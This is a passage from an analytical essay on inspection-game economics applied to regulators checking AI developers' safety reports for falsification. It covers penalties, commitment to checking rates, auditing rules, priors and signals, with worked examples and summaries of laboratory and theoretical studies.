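A more damaging objection is that the regulator may care about the penalty. If it kept the fines it imposed, exposing a false report would be worth *H* + *F* to it, and the equilibrium share of falsifiers would be *c*/(*d*(*H* + *F*)). That share is about 1.5% with a $600 million penalty and 0.6% with a $1,800 million penalty, so harsher penalties would reduce falsification. Few legislatures would let a regulator keep such sums, but officials may still find a case more worthwhile when the penalty is larger.

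Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, breaks the payoffs in Tsebelis's game into their components and fills them in from empirical studies of criminal justice. He finds that severity may affect offending, though rewards for people with no criminal record have a more certain effect. He adds that the result holds as long as the authority doesn't change its level of enforcement. Tsebelis's argument depends on the authority changing enforcement in response to harsher penalties, so the two can both be right about different situations.

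Another critic, William Bianco, argued in a 1990 exchange with Peter Ordeshook and Tsebelis that the inspected party might make a deal with the inspector not to offend. Rauhut and Junker (2009) mention this objection in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Such a deal is possible between a developer and its regulator, because they meet repeatedly. In the worked example, however, an honest developer earns zero whether or not the regulator checks, so it gains nothing from a deal unless checks also take up its time or delay its releases. The regulator would also struggle to know whether the developer was keeping its side, because it could find out only by checking or by waiting for harm.

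### What happens in the laboratory

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the paradox on 196 people in Leipzig. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced the experiment, and Rauhut and Junker describe its design. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Then, over 30 rounds, half of them could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect a potential thief. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it exposed a theft. The fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups started with the low fine and others with the high one.

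With these payoffs, the theory predicts that half of the potential thieves will steal regardless of the fine, and that the inspection rate will fall from 83% to 20% when the fine goes up. The table gives the range containing the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| | Theft, low fine | Theft, high fine | Inspection, low fine | Inspection, high fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
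| Low fine first | 54–66% | 33–46% | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| High fine first | 64–72% | 44–52% | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less often when the fine rose, which Tsebelis would expect and Becker's theory cannot explain. But the drop in inspections was far too small to keep theft constant, and theft fell by about twenty percentage points. At the high fine, inspections were common enough that stealing lost money on average, yet a third to a half of the potential thieves stole.

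Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who learn from experience and found that their results best matched players whose decisions were about half random. They conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully strategic. They acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of randomness they assumed, so the figure of one half deserves little weight. In the simulations without randomness, theft and inspection swung widely around the predicted rates. If regulators and developers behaved like that, regulators would grow complacent after a quiet period, developers would then falsify many more reports, and regulators would respond by sharply increasing checks.

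A companion experiment with 200 people changed the inspectors' rewards instead. In theory, paying inspectors more should reduce theft without making them inspect more often. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) found less theft but also more inspection. Both studies therefore suggest that people respond to their own incentives as well as to their opponent's.

Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, report a result harder to reconcile with the paradox. Their 675 participants played once, in groups of three. One person could take money intended for the German Red Cross, knowing the sanction but not the chance of detection. A second, the enforcer, set that chance between 25% and 85% and bore at least half of the cost. When a person had deliberately set the sanction, enforcers chose a higher chance of detection at higher sanctions. When a computer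 had drawn the sanction at random, this pattern disappeared. This may be because enforcers take a deliberately harsh sanction as a sign that the offence matters.

This is weaker evidence against Tsebelis than it first appears. Enforcers earned nothing for catching anybody, so a selfish one would always have picked the cheapest option, and the experiment mostly measured how much they cared about enforcement. High sanctions were also rare. Only 27 of the 151 groups in which a person chose the sanction ended up with one of the two highest. The more useful result is that potential offenders, on average, expected about the same chance of detection whatever the sanction. If developers also fail to anticipate that a regulator with a large penalty will check less, the penalty could deter them for some time before they notice.

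A company with lawyers, $200 million at stake and months to think probably resembles the strategic player in the theory more than students playing for small sums do. So does a regulator with a tight budget and a finance ministry asking what its checks achieve. The experiments make it unlikely that higher penalties have no effect, but they also confirm that inspectors inspect less when penalties rise, at least when the inspectors' pay depends on what they find.

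### Moving first

The paradox depends on the regulator being free to change how often it checks. The result is different if the regulator can commit to a checking rate and developers know this. Avenhaus and colleagues call this *inspector leadership*, because the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that, in a game with several rounds, an inspector who commits uses the same random schedule as one who doesn't, but the other player obeys the law instead of sometimes breaking it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion for inspections that can produce false alarms. It finds that, under reasonable assumptions, a party that knows the procedure in advance will comply.

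In the example, if the regulator is committed to checking 32% of developers, falsifying would cost a developer $4.8 million on average. That rate is less than one percentage point above the equilibrium rate, but it cuts the share of failing developers that falsify from 5% to zero. The regulator's total loss per failing developer falls from $12.5 million to $3.2 million, all of it spent on checks.

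Harsher penalties also help deter falsification again. With a $1,800 million penalty, a committed regulator can deter everyone by checking at a rate just over 12.5%, which costs about $1.25 million per developer. The lower checking cost is a net saving because no harm from falsified results offsets it. If the budget instead fixes the rate at 20%, a failing developer facing a $600 million penalty gains $72 million on average by falsifying, so it falsifies. A penalty above $1,050 million deters it.

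Tsebelis denies that it makes a difference if the police choose their enforcement rate first. He reasons that if they chose a higher rate than in equilibrium, the public would stop offending and the police would then want to cut back, so the higher rate couldn't last. But police who can cut back afterwards haven't committed to the higher rate. His argument shows instead that announcing a rate isn't enough without a commitment to keep it.

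### When commitment is worth having

Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, compare an enforcer that fixes its effort in advance with one that waits to see how serious the offence is. An enforcer that commits in advance deters more directly but spends too much on minor cases. One that waits can match its effort to the offence, which gives offenders who expect this a reason to keep the offence small. Leshem and Tabbach find that waiting is better when the sanction is low enough, because offenders then hardly react to the enforcer's effort, and that committing is better when the cost of additional detection rises slowly.

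Their argument applies to offences that the enforcer can see, such as an oil spill or a developer's failure to publish a risk assessment that the law requires. The regulator can notice the missing assessment and decide how much effort the case deserves. But a falsified result looks like a genuine one until somebody checks, so a regulator that waits has nothing to respond to.

For falsification, the stronger reason to hesitate before committing to a checking rate is that the regulator must also check developers whose models passed. Deterring everyone with a $600 million penalty costs about $3.1 million per developer, whether or not its model failed. If only one model in a hundred would fail, never checking would cause just $2.5 million of harm per developer, so the commitment would cost more than it saved. With a $1,800 million penalty, deterrence costs $1.25 million per developer, so the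 commitment is worthwhile. A high penalty and a binding checking rate therefore work better together, although neither helps much if the regulator is confident that almost no models fail.

Committing to an inspection rate can also backfire when the body that chooses the rate profits from violations. Suppose an inspection agency pays for its own checks and loses the equivalent of $20 million in reputation whenever a false report gets past it. If it can commit to a rate, it will check 32% of developers and deter them all, at a cost of $3.2 million per failing developer. Now suppose the government pays it a bonus of $80 million for each falsification it exposes. The agency would then do better by committing to 31%. Every failing developer would falsify, and the agency would expose about a quarter of them and make $1.7 million per failing developer after inspection costs and reputational damage.

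The same bonus would help if the agency couldn't commit to a checking rate. It would raise the agency's reward for exposing a false report from the $20 million of avoided embarrassment to $100 million, and reduce the equilibrium share of failing developers that falsify from 62.5% to 12.5%. Governments that want to use both instruments can avoid the trap by setting the checking rate themselves and leaving the agency to carry it out.

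### Binding a regulator in practice

A regulator needs some obstacle to changing its mind. Leshem and Tabbach mention contracts with employees and money that the enforcer spends before anyone offends. A regulator could hire examiners solely to check safety results, since leaving them idle would save nothing once it had promised to pay them. A budget that the regulator can spend only on checks has a similar effect. It may not guarantee a particular rate of checking, but it reduces what the regulator gives up by checking. If the regulator saw each check as costing $1 million in management time instead of $10 million, the equilibrium share of falsifiers would fall from 5% to 0.5% without any formal commitment.

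A legislature could also set a legal quota for checks. If the regulator received 40 reports a year, requiring it to check at least 13 would mean a rate of at least 32.5% and cost at least $130 million. But a regulator short of money might meet the quota with superficial checks. If these caught only two in five of the false reports checked, the chance of exposure would halve to 13%, and a $600 million penalty would no longer deter falsification. The law would therefore have to specify what counts as a check, for example by requiring examiners to rerun the test.

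Von Stengel's result shows another weakness of quotas, which is that the inspected party complies only while inspections remain. A developer that knows the regulator has finished its thirteen checks by September can falsify safely until January. The regulator could avoid this by holding a public lottery after each report arrives, with the same chance of a check every time, regardless of earlier draws. Developers could then see that the regulator was keeping its word, but could never be sure they would escape a check. However, the regulator's workload would be uncertain. With 40 reports and a 31.25% chance for each, it would do 12 or 13 checks in an average year but 16 or more in roughly one year in seven, so it would need reserve capacity.

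A regulator that deters all falsification will struggle to justify its budget, because it has no exposed cases to report. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on delegated monitoring, examines an authority that sees only how many offenders its agent detects. That count can be the same in very different situations. An agency exposes 1.6 false reports on average whether it checks 10 reports in 100 when 20 are false or 40 in 100 when 5 are false. In the model, an authority that sees only the count can get only the lower level of effort from its agent, and a higher expected punishment can even reduce deterrence by lowering the maximum monitoring the authority can obtain. If the agent is strongly motivated to fight crime for its own sake, the authority can instead obtain only high levels of monitoring. A legislature can avoid much of this problem by asking the regulator how many checks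 it completed and how thorough they were, instead of how many falsifications it exposed.

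## Which reports to check when the regulator can commit to a rule

A regulator that has committed to a certain number of checks still has to choose which reports to check. Economists study this choice using models of *costly state verification*, where one side knows the facts and the other has to pay to learn them. Most of these models assume that everyone knows the rule for choosing and that the regulator follows it.

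### Checking good news and leaving bad news alone

The idea comes from finance. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, sought partly to explain why closely held firms issue bonds with fixed payments. Investors can't see such a firm's income unless they pay to verify it, and in Townsend's model the two sides agree beforehand when to verify. A fixed debt keeps verification costs down because a lender that is paid in full doesn't need to know how much more the firm earned, so it investigates only when the firm says it can't pay.

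A borrower gains by claiming to be poor, and an AI developer gains by claiming that its model passed. The regulator should therefore check reported passes and accept reported failures, since nobody would invent a failure that costs them $200 million. If 8 of 40 developers report failures, checking 31.25% of the 32 passes takes 10 checks on average. Applying the same rate to all 40 reports would take 12.5 checks and cost $25 million more without deterring anyone. (For a capability result meant to impress investors, the good news is a high score, so that is the claim to check.)

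The lender in this arrangement investigates every default. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, instead allow random audits when someone demands payment from a person of unknown wealth. They find that efficient schemes do audit at random, and that audits become less likely as reported wealth rises. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, also find a role for random audits when the person reporting dislikes risk. Random checks are enough in the worked example too, because the penalty makes up for the reports that go unchecked.

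Border and Sobel also find that efficient schemes give money back after an audit. This allows a higher charge beforehand, so a liar who escapes the audit has paid more. A regulator could likewise charge $50 million for each reported pass and refund it when a check confirms the result. The probability of checking needed would fall from 31% to 24%. But an honest developer would pay $38 million on average to save the regulator $0.7 million in checks, which is hard to justify.

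### Checking more where the gain is larger

Developers with less to gain need fewer checks to deter them from falsifying results. Suppose one developer would gain $50 million from a false pass and another $200 million, and both face a $600 million penalty. The deterrence condition gives a checking probability of 50/(0.8 × 650), or 9.6%, for the smaller gain, compared with 31.25% for the larger one.

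The expected cost of checking is about $1 million for the first report and $3.1 million for the second. If the regulator spread the same money evenly, it would check each report with a probability of about 20%. It would then check the developer with the smaller gain twice as often as deterrence requires, while the other developer would earn $69 million on average by falsifying.

The regulator has to estimate these gains, and it should err on the high side. If it estimated the $200 million gain at $150 million, it would check only 25% of the time, and the developer would earn $40 million on average by falsifying. If it estimated the gain at $250 million, it would check 37% of the time and waste about $550,000 per report.

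Tailoring the checking rate to each developer also requires a penalty. With a $50 million penalty, the two developers need checking probabilities of 62.5% and 100%. If there is no penalty, *b*/(*b* + *F*) equals 1 whatever the gain, so the regulator has no reason to check them at different rates.

### When the regulator can only refuse approval

Some regulators can punish only by refusing approval. The deterrence condition then requires them to catch every false report, which is impossible with a check that misses one in five of them. Even if such a regulator checked every report, a falsifier would earn $40 million on average and lose nothing if caught.

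The requirement is this strict because an honest report of a failure earns nothing. A regulator can relax it by giving honest but weak reports some chance of success. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, set out the logic for a single applicant, using a model that Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman published in 2014. The applicant wants approval, no money changes hands, and a check always reveals the truth. Let *p*(*s*) be the chance that a report of result *s* leads to approval, and *q*(*s*) the chance that the regulator checks the report and then approves it. An applicant whose true result is *s* can succeed with a false report of *s′* only if no check takes place, so it prefers honesty when

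*p*(*s*) ≥ *p*(*s′*) − *q*(*s′*).

If the regulator always approves strong results and never approves weak ones, it has to check every strong report. If it approves weak results 30% of the time, checking 70% of the strong ones is enough.

In the worked example, however, each percentage point of leniency would cost the public $2.5 million per failing model and save $100,000 in checks per passing model. Leniency is therefore worthwhile only if passing models outnumber failing ones by more than 25 to 1, and in that case the regulator should approve everyone without checking. Chen and colleagues show that the best rule for one applicant is always all-or-nothing. The regulator either approves without a check, or refuses weak applicants and checks every applicant good enough to justify the cost.

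When checks are imperfect, a regulator can save money by approving some honestly reported failures. A regulator that checks every report still lets through 20% of the false ones. If it instead approved 20% of honestly reported failures, failing developers would do as well by being honest, the public would suffer the same harm, and the regulator would no longer have to check those developers' reports. If a fifth of models failed, this would save $2 million per report.

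No regulator would want to approve failed models by drawing lots. But a restricted release, for example to a few vetted customers, would give the developer the same incentive if it was worth slightly more than $40 million to the developer. It would be better for the public than the lottery if it did less than a fifth of the harm of a full release.

In Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's model, several applicants compete for one prize, and the best rule is to name a favourite in advance. As Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) summarize it in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, the favourite wins unless another applicant claims a value above a threshold. In that case, the prize goes to the applicant with the highest value after subtracting the cost of checking. This rule suits a government choosing one supplier, but it is less useful to a safety regulator, which can approve as many models as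 it likes.

Other models limit the penalty further. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), the principal always learns the truth, but only after awarding the prize, and can then impose only a limited penalty. If a developer had already earned $120 million of its $200 million when the regulator withdrew approval, it would come out $120 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. It would therefore report a failure honestly only if doing so were worth at least that much. Li (2020) combines limited penalties with costly checks in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*. The best rule in that model treats all the weakest applicants alike. Unless there are only a few applicants, it also treats all the strongest alike, so an applicant with a strong result gains nothing by exaggerating it.

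How much a test reveals also matters. Chen and colleagues find that the best kind of evidence for a single applicant shows weak results exactly but groups together everything above a cutoff, so that even the applicant can't tell good from excellent. No other evidence would be worse for the principal. AI developers design many of their own tests, so a regulator has good reason to specify in advance how finely those tests must distinguish between models.

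### Checking only the claims that change the decision

A regulator may have to weigh claims from several parties before it approves a model. Erlanson and Kleiner analyse a choice between a new policy and the status quo when each party has relevant information and the only penalty for lying is a decision against the liar. Each party can vote for or against the policy, or make a specific claim about how good or bad it would be. The decision-maker gives a vote a fixed weight and never verifies it. It gives a specific claim more weight, after subtracting the cost of checking it, and checks the claim only if it changes the decision.

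Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model would bring $120 million of benefits, and a security company claims that the release would do $40 million of harm. Checking either claim costs $10 million, so the regulator takes 10 off the size of each and counts them as +110 and −30. The total is +80, so it provisionally approves the release. A vote without a claim counts as +20 for release or −20 against it. The regulator has to check the developer's claim, because if the developer had only voted, the total would have been −10 and the regulator would have refused. It can leave the security company's claim unchecked, because it would have approved the release even if that company had only voted.

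Giving weight to an unverified vote saves money by reducing the number of checks needed. The people most tempted to lie are those with the lowest chance of getting their way. If only one weak type of applicant had that lowest chance, raising it slightly would change the decision for that type alone but reduce the checks needed on nearly everyone else. Erlanson and Kleiner conclude that the best rule therefore always treats a group of weak claims alike. They suggest that the European Commission, which reviews large mergers, could assume a standard efficiency gain even when the companies document none.

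### Graded results and fixed budgets

Many safety results have more than two grades. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, which takes most of its examples from welfare benefits and credit, allows any number. Each applicant knows its true grade and reports a grade, which may be false. Higher reported grades bring larger payments, and anyone caught misreporting loses at least as much as the payment. The principal announces an audit probability for each reported grade. If the applicants have several stable ways to respond, the model assumes they settle on the one worst for the principal.

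This pessimism matters most at the threshold. In one example with two grades, the agent does equally well by lying or being honest when the audit probability is exactly 25%. The principal's payoff is 0.25 at that probability but nearly 1.9 just above it. The principal therefore has no exact best rate and has to choose one a little above the threshold. This is why the committed regulator in the worked example checks 32% of developers rather than 31.25%.

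The central result is that applicants whose true grade is above a cutoff report honestly, while those below it claim whichever higher grade earns them the most after allowing for audits. The principal never gains by auditing reports of the lowest grade. For reports of grades above the cutoff, it caps the expected earnings from a false claim at *u* by auditing with probability (payment − *u*)/penalty, where the penalty includes the lost payment. Lowering *u* requires more audits but makes more applicants honest.

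Suppose low, medium and high safety grades are worth $0, $100 million and $200 million to a developer, with the usual $600 million penalty and 0.8 detection rate. To deter all false reports, the regulator has to check about 18% of medium reports and 31% of high ones. If it let low-grade developers pass as medium, it could stop checking medium reports and check just 16% of high ones. In the paper's simulations, this tolerance is sometimes the best policy, for example when few applicants have low grades. It would be a bad choice for dangerous models, because a safety regulator most needs to identify the lowest grade.

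In simulations with 2 to 200 grades, the benefits of a finer scale rise quickly at first and then level off. Higher penalties never hurt in this model because, as Becker argued, they replace checks.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* also considers an adaptive rule, under which the principal sees the reports before it sets the audit probabilities. In the version called a dictator strategy, the principal chooses in advance the mix of grades it wants to see. It audits at the planned rates if the reports show that mix, and otherwise it usually audits everyone. This threat eliminates every unwanted response, but the principal still does no better than with fixed rates, provided that penalties rise no faster than in proportion to payments. The rule also assumes a population so large that honest reports always show the expected mix. Among 40 developers with a one-in-five failure rate, exactly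 eight would fail in only about one year in six, so an honest industry would usually trigger the full audit.

A fixed budget creates a different problem, because each claim is less likely to be checked as more developers claim to have passed. In the model, if the budget is no larger than the number of developers times *b*/(*b* + *F*), everyone claiming the top grade is an equilibrium whatever the regulator does. The paper assumes perfect audits and leaves small populations to future work, but its reasoning also applies to the worked example, where 40 developers and a 0.8 detection rate give a threshold of 12.5 checks.

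Suppose the regulator can afford 12 checks and eight models have failed. If only one of the eight developers falsifies, the checks are spread over 33 reported passes and the falsifier loses about $33 million on average. If all eight falsify, the checks are spread over 40 passes and each falsifier earns $8 million. Honesty and mass falsification are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what developers expect of one another. A thirteenth check would make falsifying unprofitable in either case and would cost $10 million, whereas mass falsification would do about $1.5 billion of harm. The regulator should therefore budget for enough checks to deter falsification even if every developer reports a pass, or fix the chance that each report is checked instead of the number of checks.

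### Choosing safety claims by lottery

Navaie proposes a lottery for AI safety research. It would cover claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, and claims used to justify releasing a model or making a policy decision. The lottery, rather than the journal, conference or funder, would pick a predetermined share of these claims, which would then have to undergo independent reproduction or a determined attempt at refutation by a third party. Separate random spot checks would test whether researchers had released the materials they described.

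Selecting claims by lottery, rather than letting editors and funders choose, makes it harder to spare a favoured laboratory. Navaie argues that it also prevents a laboratory from avoiding verification by presenting its strongest claims as less serious. That is doubtful, because only serious claims enter the lottery. A laboratory that classifies its own claims would still have a reason to understate their seriousness, so someone else needs to classify them.

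The proposal doesn't fix the share of claims to verify, but suggests it could be higher for deployment claims. If the lottery picked one claim in ten and verification caught four false claims in five, a false claim would have an 8% chance of being exposed. The lottery would then deter only developers that stood to lose at least 11.5 times what they gained, or $2.3 billion in the worked example. A journal or funder can reject a paper or withdraw a grant, but it can't impose a loss that large, so damage to the developer's reputation would have to make up the rest. Navaie describes the scheme as an unvalidated proposal.

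A lottery can give some reports a higher chance of being checked than others. To match the probabilities for the two developers above, a report worth $200 million would need 13 tickets for every 4 given to a report worth $50 million.

### Checking past offenders more often

A regulator can also use a developer's record to decide how often to check it. Harrington (1988) proposed such a rule to explain why many firms obey regulations even though inspections are rare and fines are low. Cason and Gangadharan describe and test the rule in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. The rule divides firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and small fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and larger fines. A firm caught violating regulations in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict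 group has some chance of moving back.

In the experiment, the chance of inspection was 20% in the lenient group and 50% in the strict one, and the fines were 50 and 300. Suppose complying costs a firm 200 per round. The expected fine in the strict group is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current round would break the rules. But if passing an inspection gives it a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, complying now can save it money in later rounds. With a 90% chance of another round each time, a firm that starts in the strict group and never complies expects to pay 1,500 in total. If it complies whenever it is in the strict group, it expects to pay 877. This incentive to comply, which economists call *leverage*, disappears if the chance of returning is only 10%, because the expected total from complying is then 1,737, more than the 1,500 from never complying.

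The rule has a serious weakness for safety reports. Firms like this one comply only in the strict group, and they do so to move to the lenient group, where they gain by breaking the rules. In the long run, the firm in this example would be in the lenient group, and breaking the rules, 69% of the time. A regulator might accept that for minor pollution, but not for reports on models that could cause a catastrophe.

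Cason and Gangadharan tested the rule on 114 students, who each made 61 choices under different compliance costs and chances of returning to the lenient group. The theory predicted that everyone in the lenient group would break the rules unless complying cost almost nothing, and participants in that group broke them in 73–93% of their choices. The table shows how often participants broke the rules in the strict group.

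| Cost of complying | 10% chance of return: predicted | 10% chance of return: observed | 90% chance of return: predicted | 90% chance of return: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 22% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 100% | 49% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 64% |

A better chance of return reduced violations at every cost, so leverage exists. But at a cost of 200, where the theory predicted a fall from 100% to zero, violations fell by only 12 percentage points. Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap with a model in which people choose the more profitable option more often but not always, and make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. It predicts every observed rate to within 14 points. Under Harrington's cheapest settings, a firm only just prefers to comply, so people who choose this way would comply only about half the time. A regulator should therefore make compliance more profitable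 than violation by a wide margin.

Evidence from real inspections is more limited because nobody knows what uninspected firms did. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study in which American pulp and paper mills caught breaking the rules faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters. They also cite a study of Canadian petroleum storage that found a small deterrent effect.

In theory, adding a third group that repeat offenders can never leave would greatly reduce violations. But if checks sometimes mistake a true report for a false one, every honest firm eventually ends up in that group too, and the regulator has to inspect everyone all the time.

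A regulator that discovers a violation can also audit the developer's earlier reports. In an experiment on tax reporting that Cason and Gangadharan describe, auditing earlier years after a discovery produced more compliance than auditing later years. Participants who expected only later audits could cheat until caught and then comply for two rounds. Cason and Gangadharan point out that environmental inspectors usually can't audit earlier years, because they can't measure last year's emissions. AI regulators could, if developers had to keep their old models and test logs. A developer with three earlier false reports would then risk four penalties by filing another.

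## What the regulator knows before it checks

Before a regulator pays for a check, it may know the developer's record and have an idea of how many models fail a given test. It may also have a signal about a particular report. How much money this knowledge saves depends partly on whether developers have it too.

### How many models fail

A regulator's *prior* is what it believes before it has any evidence about a particular report. Suppose a share *r* of models fail a safety test and a share *q* of the developers with failed models report a pass. Developers whose models passed all say so. The chance that a reported pass is false is then

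*rq*/(*rq* + 1 − *r*).

A regulator that can't commit checks a pass only if this chance is at least *c*/(*d·H*), or 5%. If a fifth of models fail, falsification settles where 0.2*q* = 0.05 × (0.2*q* + 0.8). This gives *q* = 0.04/0.19, so about 21% of the failing developers falsify. (The figure was a quarter for a regulator that also spent checks on reported failures.)

If only 4% of models fail, no reported pass is suspicious enough for the regulator to check, so every developer with a failing model falsifies its result. The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates.

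| Models that fail | Failing developers that falsify | False reports per 1,000 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 26 |
| 20% | 21% | 42 |
| 10% | 47% | 47 |
| 5% | 100% | 50 |
| 4% | 100% | 40 |
| 1% | 100% | 10 |

Safer models don't necessarily lead to fewer false reports. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 5%, the number of false reports would rise slightly, because the regulator would trust the industry more, which would make falsifying results more attractive.

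An optimistic regulator may also never discover that it is wrong. If every developer whose model fails falsifies the result, a regulator that receives 40 reports will see 40 passes, just as it would if no model had failed. A few random checks each year would give it an independent estimate of the failure rate, which may justify them even when no single check is worth its cost.

The regulator can solve this problem by committing to a checking rate, unless failures are very rare. With a 4% failure rate and a $600 million penalty, a binding promise to check 31.25% of passes would cost about $3 million per developer and prevent $10 million of harm.

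The prior may also affect how costly lying should be. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender whose language is too imprecise to convey everything it knows. The best cost of lying is higher when there is more uncertainty beforehand or when the sender's information is more precise, because the sender then has more worth communicating. Both conditions probably hold for a new kind of AI model that only its developer has tested. But this "best" cost accounts for the burden on the sender as well as the quality of communication, so it isn't necessarily the cost that best protects the public from harm.

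### What a signal is worth

Suppose the regulator runs its own quick test on the public version of each model. The test flags 60% of the models that failed the developer's safety test and 10% of those that passed. The regulator checks a reported pass only if the quick test flagged the model.

With a $600 million penalty, a falsifier has to face a 25% chance of exposure. If the regulator checks a share *a* of flagged passes, that chance is 0.6 × 0.8 × *a*, so *a* has to be at least 0.25/0.48, or 52%. An honest developer has a 10% chance of being flagged, so its chance of being checked is 5.2%, compared with 31% without the signal. If 32 of 40 models pass, the signal reduces the expected cost of checking from $100 million to about $17 million.

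The cost falls by a factor of six because the signal is six times as likely to flag a failed model as a safe one. Checking flagged reports alone works only if the signal flags at least 31.25% of false reports. Below that level, even checking every flagged report would leave the chance of exposure under 25%.

Tips from whistleblowers may well have this problem. Suppose insiders reveal one falsification in twenty, and one honest report in a thousand attracts a mistaken or malicious tip. A tip would then be excellent evidence of falsification, but checking every report that attracted one would give a falsifier only a 4% chance of exposure. The regulator would still have to check about 28% of the remaining passes. A mediocre test of every model can deter falsification better than highly reliable tips that rarely arrive. Incidents after release have a further drawback, because they may reveal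 a false report only by causing the harm it concealed.

Signals also help a regulator that can't commit. A flag multiplies the odds that a report is false by six, so a flagged pass is worth checking even if only 0.87% of all passes are false. When a fifth of models fail, flags reduce the share of failing developers that falsify from 21% to 3.5%. When 4% fail, the share drops from 100% to 21%, because flags give the regulator some reports worth checking. Raising the penalty from $600 million to $1.8 billion would change none of these shares.

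*Auditing with Signals* (Macho-Stadler and Perez-Castrillo, 2000) applies similar reasoning to a tax authority that commits to an audit rule and has a free signal of each taxpayer's true income. Audit rules that maximise revenue using reported income alone are known to favour the rich, but a signal may reverse this bias. It helps the authority distinguish a poor person from a rich one who reports the same low income. Reported passes likewise all look the same to a regulator until it has some outside evidence.

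### If developers can see the flag

The sixfold saving depends on developers not knowing whether they are flagged when they report. Under the rule above, a flagged falsifier loses $133 million on average and an unflagged one gains $200 million. A developer that doesn't know whether it is flagged has a 60% chance of the loss and a 40% chance of the gain, so its expected gain from falsifying is zero.

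If developers can see whether they are flagged, the 40% of failing developers who aren't will falsify, because the regulator won't check them. To deter them too, the regulator has to check 31.25% of unflagged passes. It can then reduce its checks of flagged passes to the same 31.25%, but it will be checking as many honest reports as it did without the signal.

The savings from secrecy depend on the penalty. This table assumes that the regulator deters everyone, and the last column also assumes that it uses the flags in the cheapest way.

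| Penalty *F* | Honest passes checked if flags are public | Honest passes checked if flags are secret |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 100% | 100% |
| $200 million | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| $600 million | 31.25% | 5.2% |
| $1,800 million | 12.5% | 2.1% |

Secrecy saves nothing when the penalty is $50 million, because the regulator has to check everyone anyway. It saves the most money when the penalty is $200 million, reducing the regulator's spending by $4.7 million per honest pass. When the penalty is $1,800 million, the saving is only $1 million because checks are already rare.

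Some signals are easier to keep secret than others. A developer can run a published benchmark itself and work out whether the regulator will flag its model, so the regulator would need an unpublished test. The regulator needs no such precaution for a tip that arrives after the developer has reported.

The regulator can make its checking rule public. Developers need to know that it checks 52% of flagged passes, or the threat of a check won't deter them. The regulator can also publish the flags once the reports are in, so that outsiders can see whether it followed its rule. Over several years, however, developers may learn from the published flags what triggers them.

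### A theorem in favour of openness

*Costless Information and Costly Verification* (Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that a decision-maker with a private signal can do equally well if the signal is public.

In the model, a principal must approve or refuse an agent who always wants approval. Only the agent knows its *type*, which determines how much the principal would gain or lose by approving it. The principal can pay to learn the type with certainty, and it also gets a free signal that is more favourable, on average, for better types. It commits to a rule before seeing the signal. It can't fine or pay the agent, so the worst outcome for a liar is refusal.

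The best rule has a cutoff. If the signal is favourable enough, the principal approves without a check, whatever the agent reports. Otherwise it provisionally refuses, but the agent can appeal. The principal checks every appeal and approves if the agent's true type is worth more to it than the cost of checking. The cutoff is where approving everyone with that signal becomes better for the principal than checking appeals.

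Suppose a regulator's only penalty is refusing approval, its check is perfect and costs $10 million, and it values the release of each safe model at more than that. Approving a group without checks is better if the harm from the group's failed models is less than the cost of checking its safe ones. If each failed model would cause $250 million of harm and *x* is the share of failed models in the group, the condition is 250*x* < 10(1 − *x*), which holds when *x* is below 3.8%.

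If 4% of all models fail, about 1.8% of unflagged models and 20% of flagged ones do. The regulator therefore approves every unflagged model and checks appeals from developers of flagged models. This costs $5 million per developer on average, including the harm from failed models that it approves. Checking every reported pass would cost $9.6 million, and approving everything would cost $10 million. The signal helps the regulator here even though developers gain nothing from seeing it, since an unflagged developer gets approval whatever it says and a flagged one can get it only by passing a check.

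A cleverer rule with a secret signal couldn't do better either, though the reason is less obvious. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), the working-paper version, use a court to explain this. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and pretrial evidence is right two times out of three. Suppose the court has decided to acquit every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. If defendants know the evidence, the court has to try half of those who plead innocent. If they don't, it can try three-quarters of those whom the evidence incriminates and nobody else. This deters the guilty from pleading innocent and halves the expected cost of trials when everyone pleads truthfully.

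But the court can make the same saving without secrecy by changing which guilty defendants it acquits. It acquits a quarter of the guilty defendants with incriminating evidence and all of those with favourable evidence. It still acquits half of guilty defendants overall, and it is no worse off, because acquitting a guilty person is equally bad whatever the evidence. A guilty defendant who knows the evidence no longer has a reason to lie, because either plea leads to acquittal a quarter of the time if the evidence is incriminating and every time if it is favourable.

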